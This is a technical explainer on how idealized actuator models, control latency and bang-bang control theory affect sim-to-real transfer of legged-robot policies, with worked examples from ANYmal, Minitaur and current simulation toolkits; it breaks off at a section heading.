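# Idealized actuator models, control latency and bang-bang exploits in simulated robots

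## What an ideal actuator model leaves out

An ideal actuator model simplifies a robot simulation by having each joint instantly deliver whatever torque the controller commands, however large the torque and however fast the command changes. "Actuator" here means everything that turns a command into torque at a joint, including the drive electronics, the motor, the gearbox and, on some robots, a spring. Researchers often train a policy (the function, usually a neural network, that maps a robot's observations to its commands) on simulated joints of this kind and then run it on the real robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. The policy usually performs worse on the real robot, and this difference is called the reality gap. It comes from errors in how the simulation models ground contact, sensor noise, masses and actuators.

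In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues used ideal actuators in simulation to train a walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. When they ran the policy on the real robot, its limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. They thought the shaking was probably due to delays that the simulation had not properly accounted for.

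### From sensor to joint torque

A legged robot computes its commands from measurements that are already slightly old. In the examples in mjlab's *Observation History and Delay*, joint encoders refresh 100 times a second and a camera 30 times, so their readings can be up to 10 ms and 33 ms old before the USB or WiFi link adds any delay. Readings may also differ in age between joints when the motors share a CAN bus (a serial link common in vehicles), because the computer polls them in turn. The robot developer Menlo reproduces this in its training environment by sorting joints into three groups. The first group's readings lag by up to two steps, the second's by up to one, and the third's not at all. If these are the simulator's 5 ms physics steps, the oldest readings lag by up to 10 ms.

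ANYmal's network needs only about 25 microseconds to compute a command, but the wait between commands is much longer because a policy issues them at a fixed rate, called the policy frequency. At 50 Hz, the rate in Menlo's environment, if the robot starts to stumble just after a reading, the policy doesn't respond for almost 20 ms, and the old command stays in force until then.

The new command then travels back over the bus. In *Actuators*, part of the manual for mjlab, a robot-learning framework built on the MuJoCo physics engine, the example delay is two to five physics steps, or 4 to 10 ms at 500 steps a second.

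Latency is the total time from a change in the robot's state to the moment a command based on it takes effect. Adding these figures gives roughly 4 to 40 ms, depending largely on where in the cycle the disturbance falls, but the sum is only a rough guide because the figures come from different machines. ANYmal provides a loose check. Hwangbo and colleagues later modelled its motors using 20 ms of joint history, and they advise using a history longer than all communication delays and the mechanical response time combined. For that robot, these presumably add up to less than 20 ms.

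What reaches the joint is usually a target angle, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller beside the motor converts it to torque, a thousand or more times a second, with direct access to the encoder:

τ = Kp · (q_target − q) + Kd · (v_target − v)

Here q is the joint's angle and v its velocity. The two gains set how hard the controller reacts: Kp, the stiffness, is torque per radian of position error, and Kd, the damping, is torque per unit of velocity error. With a target velocity of zero, the first term behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target and the second like a brake. (Some versions add a third term, a torque that the policy commands directly.)

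The gains also determine how far from the joint's current position a policy must set the target to get full torque. In one of mjlab's sample configurations for the G1, a Unitree humanoid, the hip pitch joint has a stiffness of 200 N·m per radian and a torque limit of 88 N·m. With the joint at rest, a target 0.44 radians (25 degrees) away is enough to produce the maximum torque. Another example in the same manual derives the gains from the motor's inertia and a chosen response of 10 Hz. This gives a stiffness of about 40 N·m per radian, so the target must be 2.2 radians away to produce the same torque. The target doesn't have to be a position the leg will ever reach, so a policy can set it far out of range purely to obtain torque.

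The motor has to produce this torque by means of current, and current cannot jump. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* has the standard equation:

V = L · di/dt + R · i + K · ω

V is the applied voltage, i the current, L the inductance of the winding, R its resistance, K the motor constant and ω the motor's speed. Torque is K times i. After a step in voltage, the current approaches its new value with a time constant of L/R. In a winding of 0.1 millihenry and 0.1 ohm, for example, the current completes 63% of the change in 1 ms. Many motor drivers further limit how fast the current can change, to protect the electronics. The K · ω term is the back-EMF, a voltage that the spinning motor generates against its supply, which reduces the available torque as speed rises.

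Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, describe these dynamics as a low-pass filter on torque commands, which passes slow changes and weakens fast ones. An actuator's bandwidth is the highest command frequency it can follow closely, roughly 160 Hz for a simple lag of 1 ms. Pure latency shifts a command in time without changing its shape, whereas limited bandwidth flattens the command, so a rapid alternation between full forward and full reverse torque reaches the joint as a weak ripple.

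An ideal actuator model also leaves out the gearbox. A typical gearbox transmits 70 to 90% of the torque, according to Google DeepMind. It also has backlash, a small angle through which the motor turns without moving the output, and friction that resists the first movement more than later movement. How much this matters depends on the design. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes three generations of electric legs. The first had high-ratio gearboxes with so much static friction that the motor current no longer determined the joint torque. The second fixed this by adding springs or torque sensors after the gearbox, but the springs lowered the bandwidth. Most newer robots use strong motors with low gear ratios and have neither the springs nor the torque sensors.

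ANYmal was hard to model partly because its joints contain springs. The joints' response time varies with the size of the movement, so no single delay figure describes them. When Hwangbo and colleagues compared the ideal model with measured torque on these joints, which have a maximum of 40 N·m, it was off by 3.55 N·m on average, and by 5.74 N·m on motions that their trained policies produced.

### The same command in a simulator

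A simulator with ideal actuators leaves out most of this chain. Simulated time stops while the policy computes, so inference adds no delay. The observation is the exact state of every joint at that instant. The target enters the PD law in the same physics step, and the resulting torque acts directly on the joint. The simulator does keep the delay due to policy frequency, since a 50 Hz policy in simulation also holds each command for 20 ms.

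The policy gains three powers that it will not have on the robot:

- Instant torque. The joint receives the full commanded amount whatever the motor's speed, supply voltage or temperature.
- Zero delay. Each command acts on the state that the policy has just observed.
- Unlimited bandwidth. The torque can reverse at full strength as often as the command does. A 50 Hz policy that flips its target at every decision produces a clean 25 Hz square wave.

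The first and last overlap, since an actuator with unlimited bandwidth builds up torque without lag. They are still separate in practice, because a user can cap the torque without limiting how fast it changes.

Reinforcement learning, the usual training method, is a search by trial and error. The algorithm runs the policy with some randomness in its actions and scores the results with a reward, for example for walking at the commanded speed without falling. It then adjusts the network so that actions with better results become more likely. ANYmal's training went through about a quarter of a billion simulated transitions in roughly four hours. Nothing in this process checks whether a real motor could do the same, so if a violent last-moment correction keeps the simulated robot upright, the reward goes up and the correction becomes more likely. With no delay, a policy can also let the body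 tip and then push back hard, whereas a policy with 30 ms of latency would have to start sooner or push more gently. Bao and colleagues conclude that leaving out the motor's filtering often encourages policies that are too aggressive or badly timed, and that these become unstable on the robot.

A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator permits something the real robot cannot do, such as holding a foot still by reversing full hip torque every few milliseconds. A fragile policy commands only physically possible actions, but it works in a narrow range of conditions and fails when the robot is 2 kg heavier or the floor is slippery. The distinction is less clear for latency, because reacting with no delay is impossible on hardware even when the motion looks ordinary. A practical test is to add the missing limit to the simulator and continue training. The strategy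 was an exploit if it stops earning reward and disappears, whereas the policy was fragile if the same motion comes back after modest retuning.

The ANYmal failure does not show whether the policy had learned a bang-bang exploit or was only disrupted by latency. A gait that looked smooth in simulation could shake on hardware because its corrections arrived late. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained a policy with a hand-built actuator model that included tuned delays, and the robot still fell, which is some evidence that the missing delay was not the only problem.

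Bang-bang control and chattering are easy to confuse. Bang-bang control uses only the extreme values of the command and switches between them. A driver who floors the accelerator for half the distance and brakes as hard as possible for the rest is using bang-bang control with a single switch. Chattering is very rapid switching or oscillation of the command around a target, and its amplitude can be tiny. Bang-bang control is the optimal solution to some problems, so finding it in a trained policy does not prove that the simulator is flawed. Chattering well above the real actuator's bandwidth is more suspicious, because the real robot could not reproduce its effect.

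An ideal actuator model does not include the motor's temperature. The main source of heat in a real motor's winding is i²R, which does not depend on the direction of the current. A motor that alternates between full forward and full reverse torque therefore heats up as much as one that holds full torque, even if the joint barely moves. Google DeepMind puts a motor's short-term peak current at 5 to 10 times what it can sustain, so running at the peak produces 25 to 100 times the sustainable heat.

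### What current toolkits assume by default

None of the widely used toolkits requires ideal actuators for training. NVIDIA's technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes the successor to its Isaac Gym simulator, lists non-linear actuator models among the key features. The models in Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* range from a DC motor with speed-dependent limits to neural networks that predict torque from joint history. Google DeepMind's MuJoCo added a detailed motor model with optional inductance, heating and friction on April 14, 2026, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026). mjlab (2026), first released in January of that year, also has DC motor and learned models.

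The defaults are another matter.

| Toolkit | Simple option | Torque limit if the user sets none | Delay if the user sets none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | PD drive inside the physics engine | Value in the robot's description file | None |
| MuJoCo | Direct motor or position servo | None | None |
| mjlab | Built-in position actuator | None | None |

Isaac Lab's simple option is an "implicit" actuator, in which the physics engine solves the PD law as if the controller ran continuously. This is even more ideal than a fast real control loop. According to the older documentation of Orbit, Isaac Lab's predecessor, such a drive "does not truly model how the drives work in the physical world". Isaac Lab also has an actuator class for modeling delay, but its minimum and maximum delays both default to 0 steps in *Source code for isaaclab.actuators.actuator_pd_cfg*, so choosing that class does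 not by itself add any delay.

MuJoCo's defaults are also idealized. According to its *XML Reference*, an actuator has no delay by default, the position servo's smoothing filter is off, and the engine clamps the force only if the model specifies a range or limit. Even the 2026 motor element treats current as instantaneous unless the user supplies an inductance or a time constant. In mjlab, the ideal PD actuator has an infinite torque limit by default, though the DC motor version triggers a warning if the limit is left infinite. Most of mjlab's sample configurations do set a torque limit, so zero delay and unlimited bandwidth probably remain in training more often than unlimited torque does.

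There are decent reasons for these choices. The right delay differs between robots, and a delay of zero is at least recognisable as a placeholder. More realistic actuator models can also be less numerically stable. mjlab's custom and learned actuators compute torque outside the physics solver, which makes them less robust than the built-in ones at high gains or with large time steps.

A user who wants delay has to decide where to put it. In mjlab's terms, command delay makes the target arrive late, but the PD loop still uses current joint readings. Observation delay makes the policy's input out of date. A real robot has both, so setting only one leaves half of the round trip without delay. Newton, a newer physics engine, has a separate command delay for each joint, and a delay of zero steps applies the current command immediately. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* describes a shared format, which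 the company is testing, that stores the actuator model with the robot's description. The same model can then run in both Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, though someone still has to measure its parameters.

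## The 1950s to 2017: why full force is often optimal, and what delay does to it

Control engineers used full-force switching long before anyone trained a policy in simulation, because relays were a cheap way to drive motors and had no intermediate settings. Hemesath (1964), in *On the Determination of Time Optimal Controls for Linear Stationary Systems*, describes a simple position servo. When the shaft is away from its target, the relay drives it back at full voltage, and when the error changes sign, the relay reverses the voltage. By then the shaft is moving fast, so it overshoots. It keeps swinging back and forth at constant amplitude unless there is damping, which makes the swings shrink and quicken. Engineers called this "hunting" and found that reversing the relay before the error reached zero reduced it.

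In 1950 Hopkin defined the best response as the one that brings the system to rest with zero error in the shortest time. He and McDonald both argued, without a rigorous proof, that a second-order system with real characteristic roots does this by always using full force in one direction or the other. The force reverses when the error and its rate of change reach a certain curve.

### The bang-bang theorems

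Bellman, Glicksberg and Gross (1955), in *On the "Bang-Bang" Control Problem*, supplied a proof for a much wider class of systems (the journal version appeared in 1956). They considered

dz/dt = A·z + f

where z is a list of n state variables, A is a constant matrix and f is the control. Each component of f must stay between −1 and 1, and the eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, so the system settles to rest if left alone. They proved that some control brings the system to rest in minimum time using only the values +1 and −1. If the eigenvalues are also real and distinct, each component needs to change sign at most n − 1 times.

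The proof uses the set of starting states from which the system can reach rest within t seconds, which is convex and grows with t. The minimum time for a given starting state is the t at which the set first includes that state. The state is then on the set's edge, so a flat plane can touch the set there with the whole set on one side. To bring the system to rest in that time, the control has to push as far as possible in the direction perpendicular to the plane at every instant, since any force held back would leave the system short. With each component of the control limited to ±1, each must equal the sign of a certain function of time. For real eigenvalues, this function is a sum of n exponentials, which crosses zero at most n − 1 times.

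Joseph LaSalle extended the theory to linear systems whose properties change over time. LaSalle's *The 'bang-bang' principle* (1960) covers a slightly different result that is also named after him. If a linear system can reach a state in a given time with some allowed control, it can also reach that state in the same time with a bang-bang control. *Constructive reachability for linear control problems under conic constraints* (2024) gives the modern form, in which the extreme points of a convex set of controls replace the values ±1. Restricting a linear system to full-force commands therefore does not make it slower, though other controls may be equally fast.

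### Deriving the switch from the maximum principle

The mathematician Lev Pontryagin developed the more general tool, the maximum principle, in Moscow. According to *How to mathematically optimize drug regimens using optimal control*, two Soviet Air Force engineers brought him a minimum-time aircraft problem with five differential equations and three controls. He couldn't solve it, and developed the method in response.

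Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply it in terms close to those of reinforcement learning. The state s changes according to

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

where the command a lies between −1 and 1. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), a reward for the state minus a cost for the action. The state can enter in any way, but the command must enter linearly. Robots with ideal actuators roughly fit this description, because at a given posture and speed the joint accelerations are linear in the joint torques, at least while the contacts with the ground stay the same.

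The principle uses a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The vector p, the costate, measures how much the future score would rise per unit change in each state variable. H therefore combines the reward available now with the value of where the state is heading. On an optimal path, the command must maximise H at every instant. Only two terms contain a, so the problem reduces to maximising

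φ·a − c(a), where φ = p·g(s)

The function φ is the switching function, and it gives the benefit of pushing slightly harder in the positive direction.

If actions carry no penalty, only φ·a remains. This is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the allowed interval. The best command is therefore +1 when φ is positive and −1 when φ is negative. The size of φ doesn't matter, so even a tiny advantage justifies full force.

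A cost on the action changes the answer, and the form of the cost matters:

- With c = |a|, the best command is 0 while φ lies between −1 and 1, and full force outside that range. Control theorists call this bang-off-bang control.
- With c = a², the best command is φ/2, cut off at ±1. The force is now graded, and it reaches its limit only when |φ| is 2 or more.

The weight on the cost matters too. If the cost is k·a², the command becomes φ/(2k), which still hits the limit whenever |φ| exceeds 2k. So a very small torque penalty in a reward leaves the command at full force most of the time, even if the penalty is quadratic.

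### Moving a mass one metre

The standard example is a mass on a frictionless track, which Daniel Liberzon describes in his textbook on optimal control as parking a car in minimum time. Suppose a 1 kg mass starts at rest 1 metre from the target, and the force on it cannot exceed 1 newton.

The state consists of position and velocity, and the force acts only on velocity, so φ is the costate for velocity. Under the maximum principle, this costate is a linear function of time, so it crosses zero at most once and the best control switches at most once. By symmetry, the switch comes halfway. The mass accelerates at full force for one second, covering half a metre and reaching 1 m/s, then brakes at full force for another second and stops on the target, two seconds after it started.

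The rule also works as feedback, so the controller doesn't need a clock. The controller switches direction on the curve x = −½·|v|·v, where x is the position relative to the target and v is the velocity. It pushes forwards below the curve and backwards above it.

With 2.5 seconds allowed and a penalty on force, the switching function is still a straight line in time, but the two penalty rules turn it into different force profiles.

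| Quantity minimised | Force over time | Duration | Total of absolute force (N·s) | Total of squared force (N²·s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +1 N for 1 s, then −1 N for 1 s | 2 s | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Absolute force | +1 N for 0.5 s, none for 1.5 s, −1 N for 0.5 s | 2.5 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Squared force | Steady fall from +0.96 N to −0.96 N | 2.5 s | 1.2 | 0.77 |

The last column matters most for a motor because it is proportional to the heat in the winding. Taking 25% longer cuts the heat by about 62%. A reward based only on speed gives no credit for this reduction.

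Bang-bang control can still be optimal when a real motor's force lags behind the command. If the lag is simple, the force becomes a third state variable and the system still has only real eigenvalues. Liberzon gives a limit of n − 1 switches for every linear system of that kind, where n is the number of state variables, and *Conditions for Normality of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) still relies on it. The fastest command is therefore still full force, with up to two switches, although the force that reaches the mass is smoother. A known, fixed delay changes even less, because the best sequence of commands is the same and only arrives later. Both lag and delay affect timing, so a controller that ignores them will switch at the wrong moment.

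The limit on the number of switches depends on the eigenvalues being real. In systems that oscillate, such as a mass on a spring, the fastest control can need any number of switches if the system starts far enough from its target. *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023) includes this result in its treatment of minimum-time problems.

### Singular arcs and chattering

The rule "take the sign of φ" does not determine the command when φ is zero. If φ is zero only for an instant, the command switches at that point. But φ can also stay at zero for a while, and on that stretch of the path, which control theorists call a singular arc, the best command is often an intermediate value.

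As a simple case, suppose a joint with some friction earns reward for staying close to a target speed, with no penalty for using force. The best control applies full force until the joint reaches the target speed, then just enough force to balance the friction. From then on, a small change of speed in either direction has no first-order effect on the score, so φ is zero. The joint therefore has a singular arc, even though it is linear and controllable (the command can steer it to any state), because its reward depends on the state. Seyde and colleagues mention that controllable linear systems have no singular arcs, which is true of minimum-time problems but not of this one.

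Nonlinear systems can have singular arcs even when the only objective is to minimize time. Liberzon gives an example with two variables, where dx₁/dt = x₂² − 1 and dx₂/dt = u, and the goal is to get from (1, 0) to (0, 0). Any push moves x₂ away from zero and slows the approach, so the fastest control is u = 0 throughout. No bang-bang control matches that time, so LaSalle's principle fails here too. For robots, which are nonlinear, the theory therefore makes full force likely when the objective doesn't penalize actions, but doesn't guarantee it.

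A controller restricted to ±1 can only approximate an intermediate force by switching quickly between the extremes so that they average to that force. Faster switching gives a better approximation, which is one reason controllers chatter.

In the other, chattering is exactly optimal. Fuller's problem uses the same mass and track as the Soviet-era minimum-time problem, but minimises the total squared distance from the target instead of the time. There are no singular arcs apart from sitting at the target, so the best control is bang-bang, but it now switches infinitely often before the mass comes to rest. The switching curve has almost the same shape as before, x = −0.445·|v|·v instead of −0.5·|v|·v. With the smaller coefficient, the force reverses slightly later each time, so the mass overshoots the target and has to come back. The 0.445 also implies that each interval between switches is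 about a quarter as long as the one before. If one interval lasts a second, the fifth after it lasts less than a millisecond, which is shorter than the electrical lag of many motors.

Robot rewards often include squared error, so this case matters in practice. Liberzon describes a family of costs between the two problems, in which the controller minimises the total of |x| raised to some power. One switch is enough up to a power of about 0.35, above which the number of switches is infinite.

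A simulator cannot reproduce infinite switching, because it has a finite number of time steps. Seyde and colleagues note this and add that the maximum principle does not carry over directly to discrete time, but they found their time steps short enough for the continuous theory to be a good approximation. The chattering shrinks to a ripple whose size depends on the time step.

### The same switch with a delay

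The effect of delay is easiest to see in a controller that only tries to stop a joint. It applies an acceleration of fixed size U against the direction of motion, but it reads the velocity τ seconds late (τ now stands for delay, not torque):

dv/dt = −U · sign(v(t − τ))

Suppose the joint has been moving forwards for some time and the controller is braking it. When the velocity reaches zero, the reading still shows forward motion, so the braking continues for another τ seconds. By the time the command reverses, the joint is moving backwards at speed Uτ. It takes τ seconds to return to zero, but the reading is still τ seconds behind, so the command doesn't reverse again until the joint is moving forwards at Uτ. The cycle then repeats, and the velocity traces a triangular wave with amplitude Uτ and period 4τ.

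A torque of 40 N·m, the maximum at ANYmal's joints, would give a limb with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² an acceleration of 400 rad/s². With U at that value and τ = 10 ms, the joint's velocity swings between +4 and −4 rad/s 25 times a second, and its angle moves back and forth by Uτ², or 0.04 radians (a little over 2 degrees).

A shorter delay makes the oscillation smaller and faster but never removes it, because the sign function outputs full force for even the smallest error. A graded controller can remain stable with the same delay if its gains are low enough. The swing grows with the square of the delay. Over the rough range of 4 to 40 ms estimated earlier for legged robots, it goes from about 0.4 degrees at 62.5 Hz to about 37 degrees at 6.25 Hz. Weaker torque reduces the swing but doesn't change the frequency. So if a robot shakes at close to 1/(4τ), delayed switching is a plausible cause,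 although gearbox backlash and flexible joints can also produce oscillations.

In a simulator with no delay, the same controller looks almost harmless. If it updates at every physics step of length h, the velocity can overshoot only by what it gains in one step. In the symmetric case, the velocity alternates between +Uh/2 and −Uh/2 with a period of 2h. With 2 ms steps, the amplitude is 0.4 rad/s and the frequency is 250 Hz, and the joint angle moves by less than a twentieth of a degree. The 10 ms delay makes the velocity ten times larger and the movement at least fifty times larger.

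The comparison depends on how often the controller can switch. Holding a command for h seconds acts here like a delay of h/2. A 50 Hz policy that commands torque directly would therefore produce the full ±4 rad/s at 25 Hz even with ideal actuators, which training could penalise. The favourable result requires switching at close to the physics rate, from either a fast policy or a PD loop with gains so high that it saturates on small errors.

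Limited motor bandwidth also gives little protection. A motor with a 1 ms lag weakens a 250 Hz command to a little over half its strength but passes a 25 Hz command almost unchanged. The lag therefore removes much of the fast ripple, which was harmless in simulation, but very little of the slower oscillation that shakes the robot.

As with hunting relays, the remedy is to switch earlier. If the controller stores the commands it gave over the last τ seconds, it can calculate the present velocity from the delayed reading and respond to that instead. With an accurate model, the oscillation shrinks back to the size of the ripple. A cruder fix is to apply no force when the reading is below Uτ. Braking then ends exactly when the joint stops, but in the example above, the controller also applies no force against real motion slower than 4 rad/s.

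### Switching in early reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers took up bang-bang problems very early, according to Seyde and colleagues, mostly in tasks already known to require this kind of control. The classic pole-balancing task of the 1980s allowed only bang-bang control. To keep a pole upright on a cart, the learner chose at each step whether to push the cart left or right with a fixed force.

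Later learners could choose any command in a continuous range, but researchers often saw their policies move to the extremes anyway. Most of the work that followed tried to prevent this, but some made use of it. In the 2017 Learning to Run contest, entrants trained a simulated human body driven by muscles. The score depended on how far it ran in the simulator, and there was no physical runner to damage. Several teams reduced the continuous muscle commands to a few discrete levels to make the search easier.

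## 2018: a motor model and measured latency on the Minitaur robot

A year after the Learning to Run contest, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, trained running policies in simulation and ran them on Minitaur, a small four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Its eight motors, two per leg, drive the legs without a gearbox. The policy chose a target pose for each leg 150 to 200 times a second. Its reward was the distance covered minus a small penalty for mechanical energy (torque times joint speed). The penalty is proportional to torque and is zero when the joint isn't moving, so it does little to favour graded force over full force.

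The team started with the Bullet physics engine's own motors and no latency. A policy trained this way learned a slow walk, and the real Minitaur fell immediately when it ran the policy. The team suspected that Bullet's motors damped the motion too heavily. So an idealized actuator doesn't always produce the violent movement that the theory might lead one to expect, and here the reason is how Bullet computes position control.

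### Why Bullet's motors stay stable at high gains

Bullet's position control has the same two gains as a PD controller, but it uses them in a constraint:

kp · (q_target − q_next) + kd · (v_target − v_next) = 0

Here q_next and v_next are the joint's angle and velocity at the end of the current time step. A real PD controller computes a torque from the latest readings. Bullet instead solves for the torque that will make the equation true at the end of the step, and applies it.

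Suppose the target velocity is zero and the step lasts h seconds, so that q_next = q + h · v_next. Substituting this into the constraint gives the position error after one step:

error_next = error · kd / (kd + h · kp)

The fraction is between 0 and 1 for any positive gains, so the error shrinks at every step and never changes sign. It doesn't depend on the joint's inertia, because Bullet supplies whatever torque the motion needs, up to a maximum. (Erwin Coumans, Bullet's author, made a similar point about velocity control in *Doubts about setJointMotorControl2 implementation*, where he told the forum user locked21 that the maximum force determines how fast the joint reaches its target.) With kp = 40, kd = 2 and a 10 ms step, each step leaves 83% of the error. Multiplying both gains by 100 still leaves 83%, since only their ratio matters.

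The same hundredfold increase makes an ordinary PD loop unstable. For example, if a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² and a damping gain of 200 passes its target at 1 rad/s, the controller commands 200 N·m of braking torque and holds it for 10 ms. This changes the velocity by 20 rad/s, so the joint ends up moving backwards at 19 rad/s, and the next correction is 19 times larger. On a real robot, the torque limit would stop the growth, but the controller would then flip between full forward and full reverse torque. A policy trained with Bullet's constraint would never encounter this instability during training.

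Computer animators want this kind of stability. In *Stable Proportional-Derivative Controllers*, Tan, Liu and Turk designed a PD controller that computes its torque from a prediction of the next state. They compared it with an ordinary PD controller on a two-link pendulum simulated at 60 steps a second. Both were fairly stable at position gains of 30 and 300. At 3,000 and 30,000, the ordinary controller diverged and crashed the simulation, while theirs followed the target closely. They also note that fully implicit integrators, which solve for the whole next state, usually damp motion too much. This is consistent with the slow walk on Minitaur, though nobody isolated the cause there. The implicit actuators in today's Isaac Lab use a similar idea.

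Replacing the constraint with a real PD law requires shorter time steps. Coumans, one of the Minitaur researchers, published a version of the training code as *minitaur gym environment with bunny on its back* (2017). It cuts the physics step from 10 ms to 2 ms whenever PD control or the accurate motor model is on, because, according to a comment in the code, PD control needs the shorter step for stability. *Control Gain Tuning (Discrete-Time)*, a guide for another physics engine, DART, gives the rule of thumb that the joint's natural frequency in radians per second, times the step in seconds, should be comfortably below 1, and often nearer 0.1 for stiff tracking. With an inertia of 0.1 and a position gain of 40, the natural frequency is √(40/0.1) = 20 rad/s, so the stricter figure gives a 5 ms step, or 2.5 ms if the gain is quadrupled.

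### From battery voltage to torque

In the new model, the PD controller sets a voltage:

V_motor = V_battery · (kp · (q_target − q) − kd · v)

Both q and v are present readings, and the target velocity is zero because Ghost Robotics' controller works that way. The electronics produce V_motor by pulse-width modulation, which means switching the battery on and off rapidly and varying the fraction of time it is on. The gains therefore turn an error into a fraction of the battery voltage. In Coumans's code the default kp is 1.0, so an error of one radian produces a command for the full battery voltage.

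The standard motor equation, with the inductance left out, then gives the torque:

torque = K · (V_motor − K · v) / R

The model subtracts the back-EMF, K · v, from the motor voltage and divides the result by R to get the current. It leaves out inductance, so the current adjusts instantly and the electrical bandwidth is still unlimited, but the torque now depends on speed.

With a 16 V battery, K = 0.1 and R = 0.2 ohm, for example, full voltage at standstill drives 80 A and produces 8 N·m. At 80 rad/s the back-EMF is 8 V, half the supply voltage, so the current and torque are halved. At 160 rad/s the torque is zero. If the controller applies the full 16 V in reverse while the motor is turning forwards at 80 rad/s, the two voltages add up to 24 V and drive 120 A, 50% more than at standstill. Full-force switching on a moving joint can therefore draw more current than holding full torque at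 rest, unless the driver limits it.

The back-EMF also acts like extra damping, reducing the torque by K²/R for each rad/s of speed. It arises in the winding itself, so no sensor or computer delays it.

With only these equations, policies that worked in simulation often made the real Minitaur sink to its feet or left it unable to lift them. The linear relation between current and torque holds only for an ideal motor. In a real motor, torque levels off as current rises, which Google DeepMind attributes to saturation of the magnetic field in the motor's core, lowering the torque constant at high current. Tan and colleagues replaced the linear relation with a piecewise-linear curve and used it to look up the torque for each current. When they drove one motor along a sine wave, its simulated movement agreed with the measured movement. MuJoCo's 2026 DC motor element does not model this saturation.

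### Timing a voltage spike

Minitaur has two control loops with very different delays. A microcontroller reads the sensors and runs the PD law. It is too weak to run a neural network, so it sends the readings over a serial link to an Nvidia Jetson TX2 computer, which runs the policy and sends the leg targets back.

To measure latency, the team sent a voltage spike lasting one time step, just enough to move a motor slightly, and timed how long the movement took to appear in the reported readings. This measures from the command instead of from the change in the robot's state, but it covers the same round trip and needs no separate figures for the bus, motor and encoder. The latency was 3 ms for the microcontroller's loop and typically 15 to 19 ms for the policy's loop. The policy sends 150 to 200 commands a second, so it issues roughly two to four commands before it can observe the effect of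 the first.

The simulator reproduces the latency by keeping a list of past observations with their times. To give the policy an observation at time t, it interpolates linearly between the two stored observations on either side of t minus the latency. With observations stored every 2 ms and a latency of 15 ms, for example, a request at 100 ms returns the average of the readings from 84 and 86 ms. The latency doesn't have to be a whole number of steps, and the PD loop can have its own shorter latency. The simulator delays only the observations, so commands take effect immediately. For a fixed delay, this makes little difference to stability, which depends on the total delay around the loop.

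Researchers had to write this kind of code themselves for years. MuJoCo 3.5.0, released on February 12, 2026, added built-in delays for actuators and sensors, which also use stored histories.

### How much delay a joint can tolerate

According to Tan and colleagues, a controller is stable over a much wider range in simulation than on hardware because simulated feedback is instant. The difference can be calculated for a single frictionless joint with inertia I = 0.1 kg·m², damping gain Kd = 2 N·m·s/rad and position gain Kp of either 40 or 160 N·m/rad. The target is zero, and the whole PD torque arrives T seconds late.

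First, find the frequency at which an oscillation could sustain itself. A joint swinging at ω radians per second with an amplitude of 1 radian needs a torque of amplitude I·ω². The PD controller returns a torque of amplitude √(Kp² + Kd²·ω²), because its spring and brake terms peak a quarter of a cycle apart. Setting the two equal and squaring gives

I²·ω⁴ = Kp² + Kd²·ω²

which is a quadratic equation in ω², with the solution

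ω² = (Kd² + √(Kd⁴ + 4·I²·Kp²)) / (2·I²)

For Kp = 40, the square root is √(16 + 64) = 8.94, so ω² = 12.94/0.02 = 647 and ω = 25.4 rad/s.

At that frequency, the brake term puts the torque ahead of a pure spring's by an angle of arctan(Kd·ω/Kp), which here is arctan(50.9/40) = 51.8 degrees, or 0.905 radians. This lead takes energy out of the swing. Control engineers call it the phase margin. *A Planning and Control Framework for Humanoid Systems* (2017) defines it equivalently as 180 degrees plus the phase of the open loop at the same frequency.

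A delay of T seconds uses up ω·T radians of the lead. The joint is on the edge of instability when nothing is left, at

T = 0.905 / 25.4 = 0.036 s

or 36 ms. With a longer delay, the controller feeds energy into the swing, which grows until something limits it.

For Kp = 160, the square root is √(16 + 1024) = 32.2, so ω² = 36.2/0.02 = 1,812 and ω = 42.6 rad/s. The lead is arctan(85.1/160) = 28.0 degrees, or 0.489 radians, and the delay margin is 0.489/42.6, about 11 ms. The table adds a case in which the damping gain doubles when the position gain quadruples, which preserves the shape of the response.

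| | Kp = 40, Kd = 2 | Kp = 160, Kd = 2 | Kp = 160, Kd = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the sustained swing | 4.0 Hz | 6.8 Hz | 8.1 Hz |
| Phase margin | 51.8° | 28.0° | 51.8° |
| Delay margin | 36 ms | 11 ms | 18 ms |

Quadrupling the stiffness alone reduces the delay margin by about two thirds, and extra damping recovers only part of that loss. This joint isn't Minitaur's, but the robot's measured delays can be applied to it. With a 3 ms delay, the loop would be stable in all three cases. With a delay of 15 to 19 ms, it would be stable with the soft gains, unstable with the second set and borderline with the third. All three are stable without delay, so a simulator with ideal actuators would not reveal the problem with stiff gains. Researchers later tested soft and stiff gains on robots directly.

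Studies of joint control reached similar results before and after the Minitaur work. In a simplified leg model, *Hybrid leg compliance enables robots to operate with sensorimotor delays* (2021) found that adding delay caused large oscillations and eventually instability when the controller supplied all of the joint's stiffness, with no physical spring. *Stability and Performance Limits of Latency-Prone Distributed Feedback Controllers* (2015) tested delays of 1 to 25 ms in the stiffness and damping terms separately and found that delay in the damping term hurt stability far more. This supports computing at least the damping next to the motor.

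How far this holds depends on the joint's damping. In the example with Kp = 40, raising Kd to 4 makes the joint critically damped, so it returns to its target as fast as it can without overshooting. It then tolerates 33 ms of delay in the damping term alone, or 137 ms in the stiffness term alone. With Kp = 160 and Kd = 2, the joint is poorly damped and tolerates more delay in the damping term alone (31 ms) than in the stiffness term alone (13 ms).

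A policy adds a second feedback loop around the PD controller. It reads the body's tilt and adjusts the leg targets, so a policy that reacts strongly to small tilts resembles a high-gain controller. The policy's loop has a longer delay than the PD controller's, but training without latency does not discourage strong reactions.

### Three ways of training the same trot

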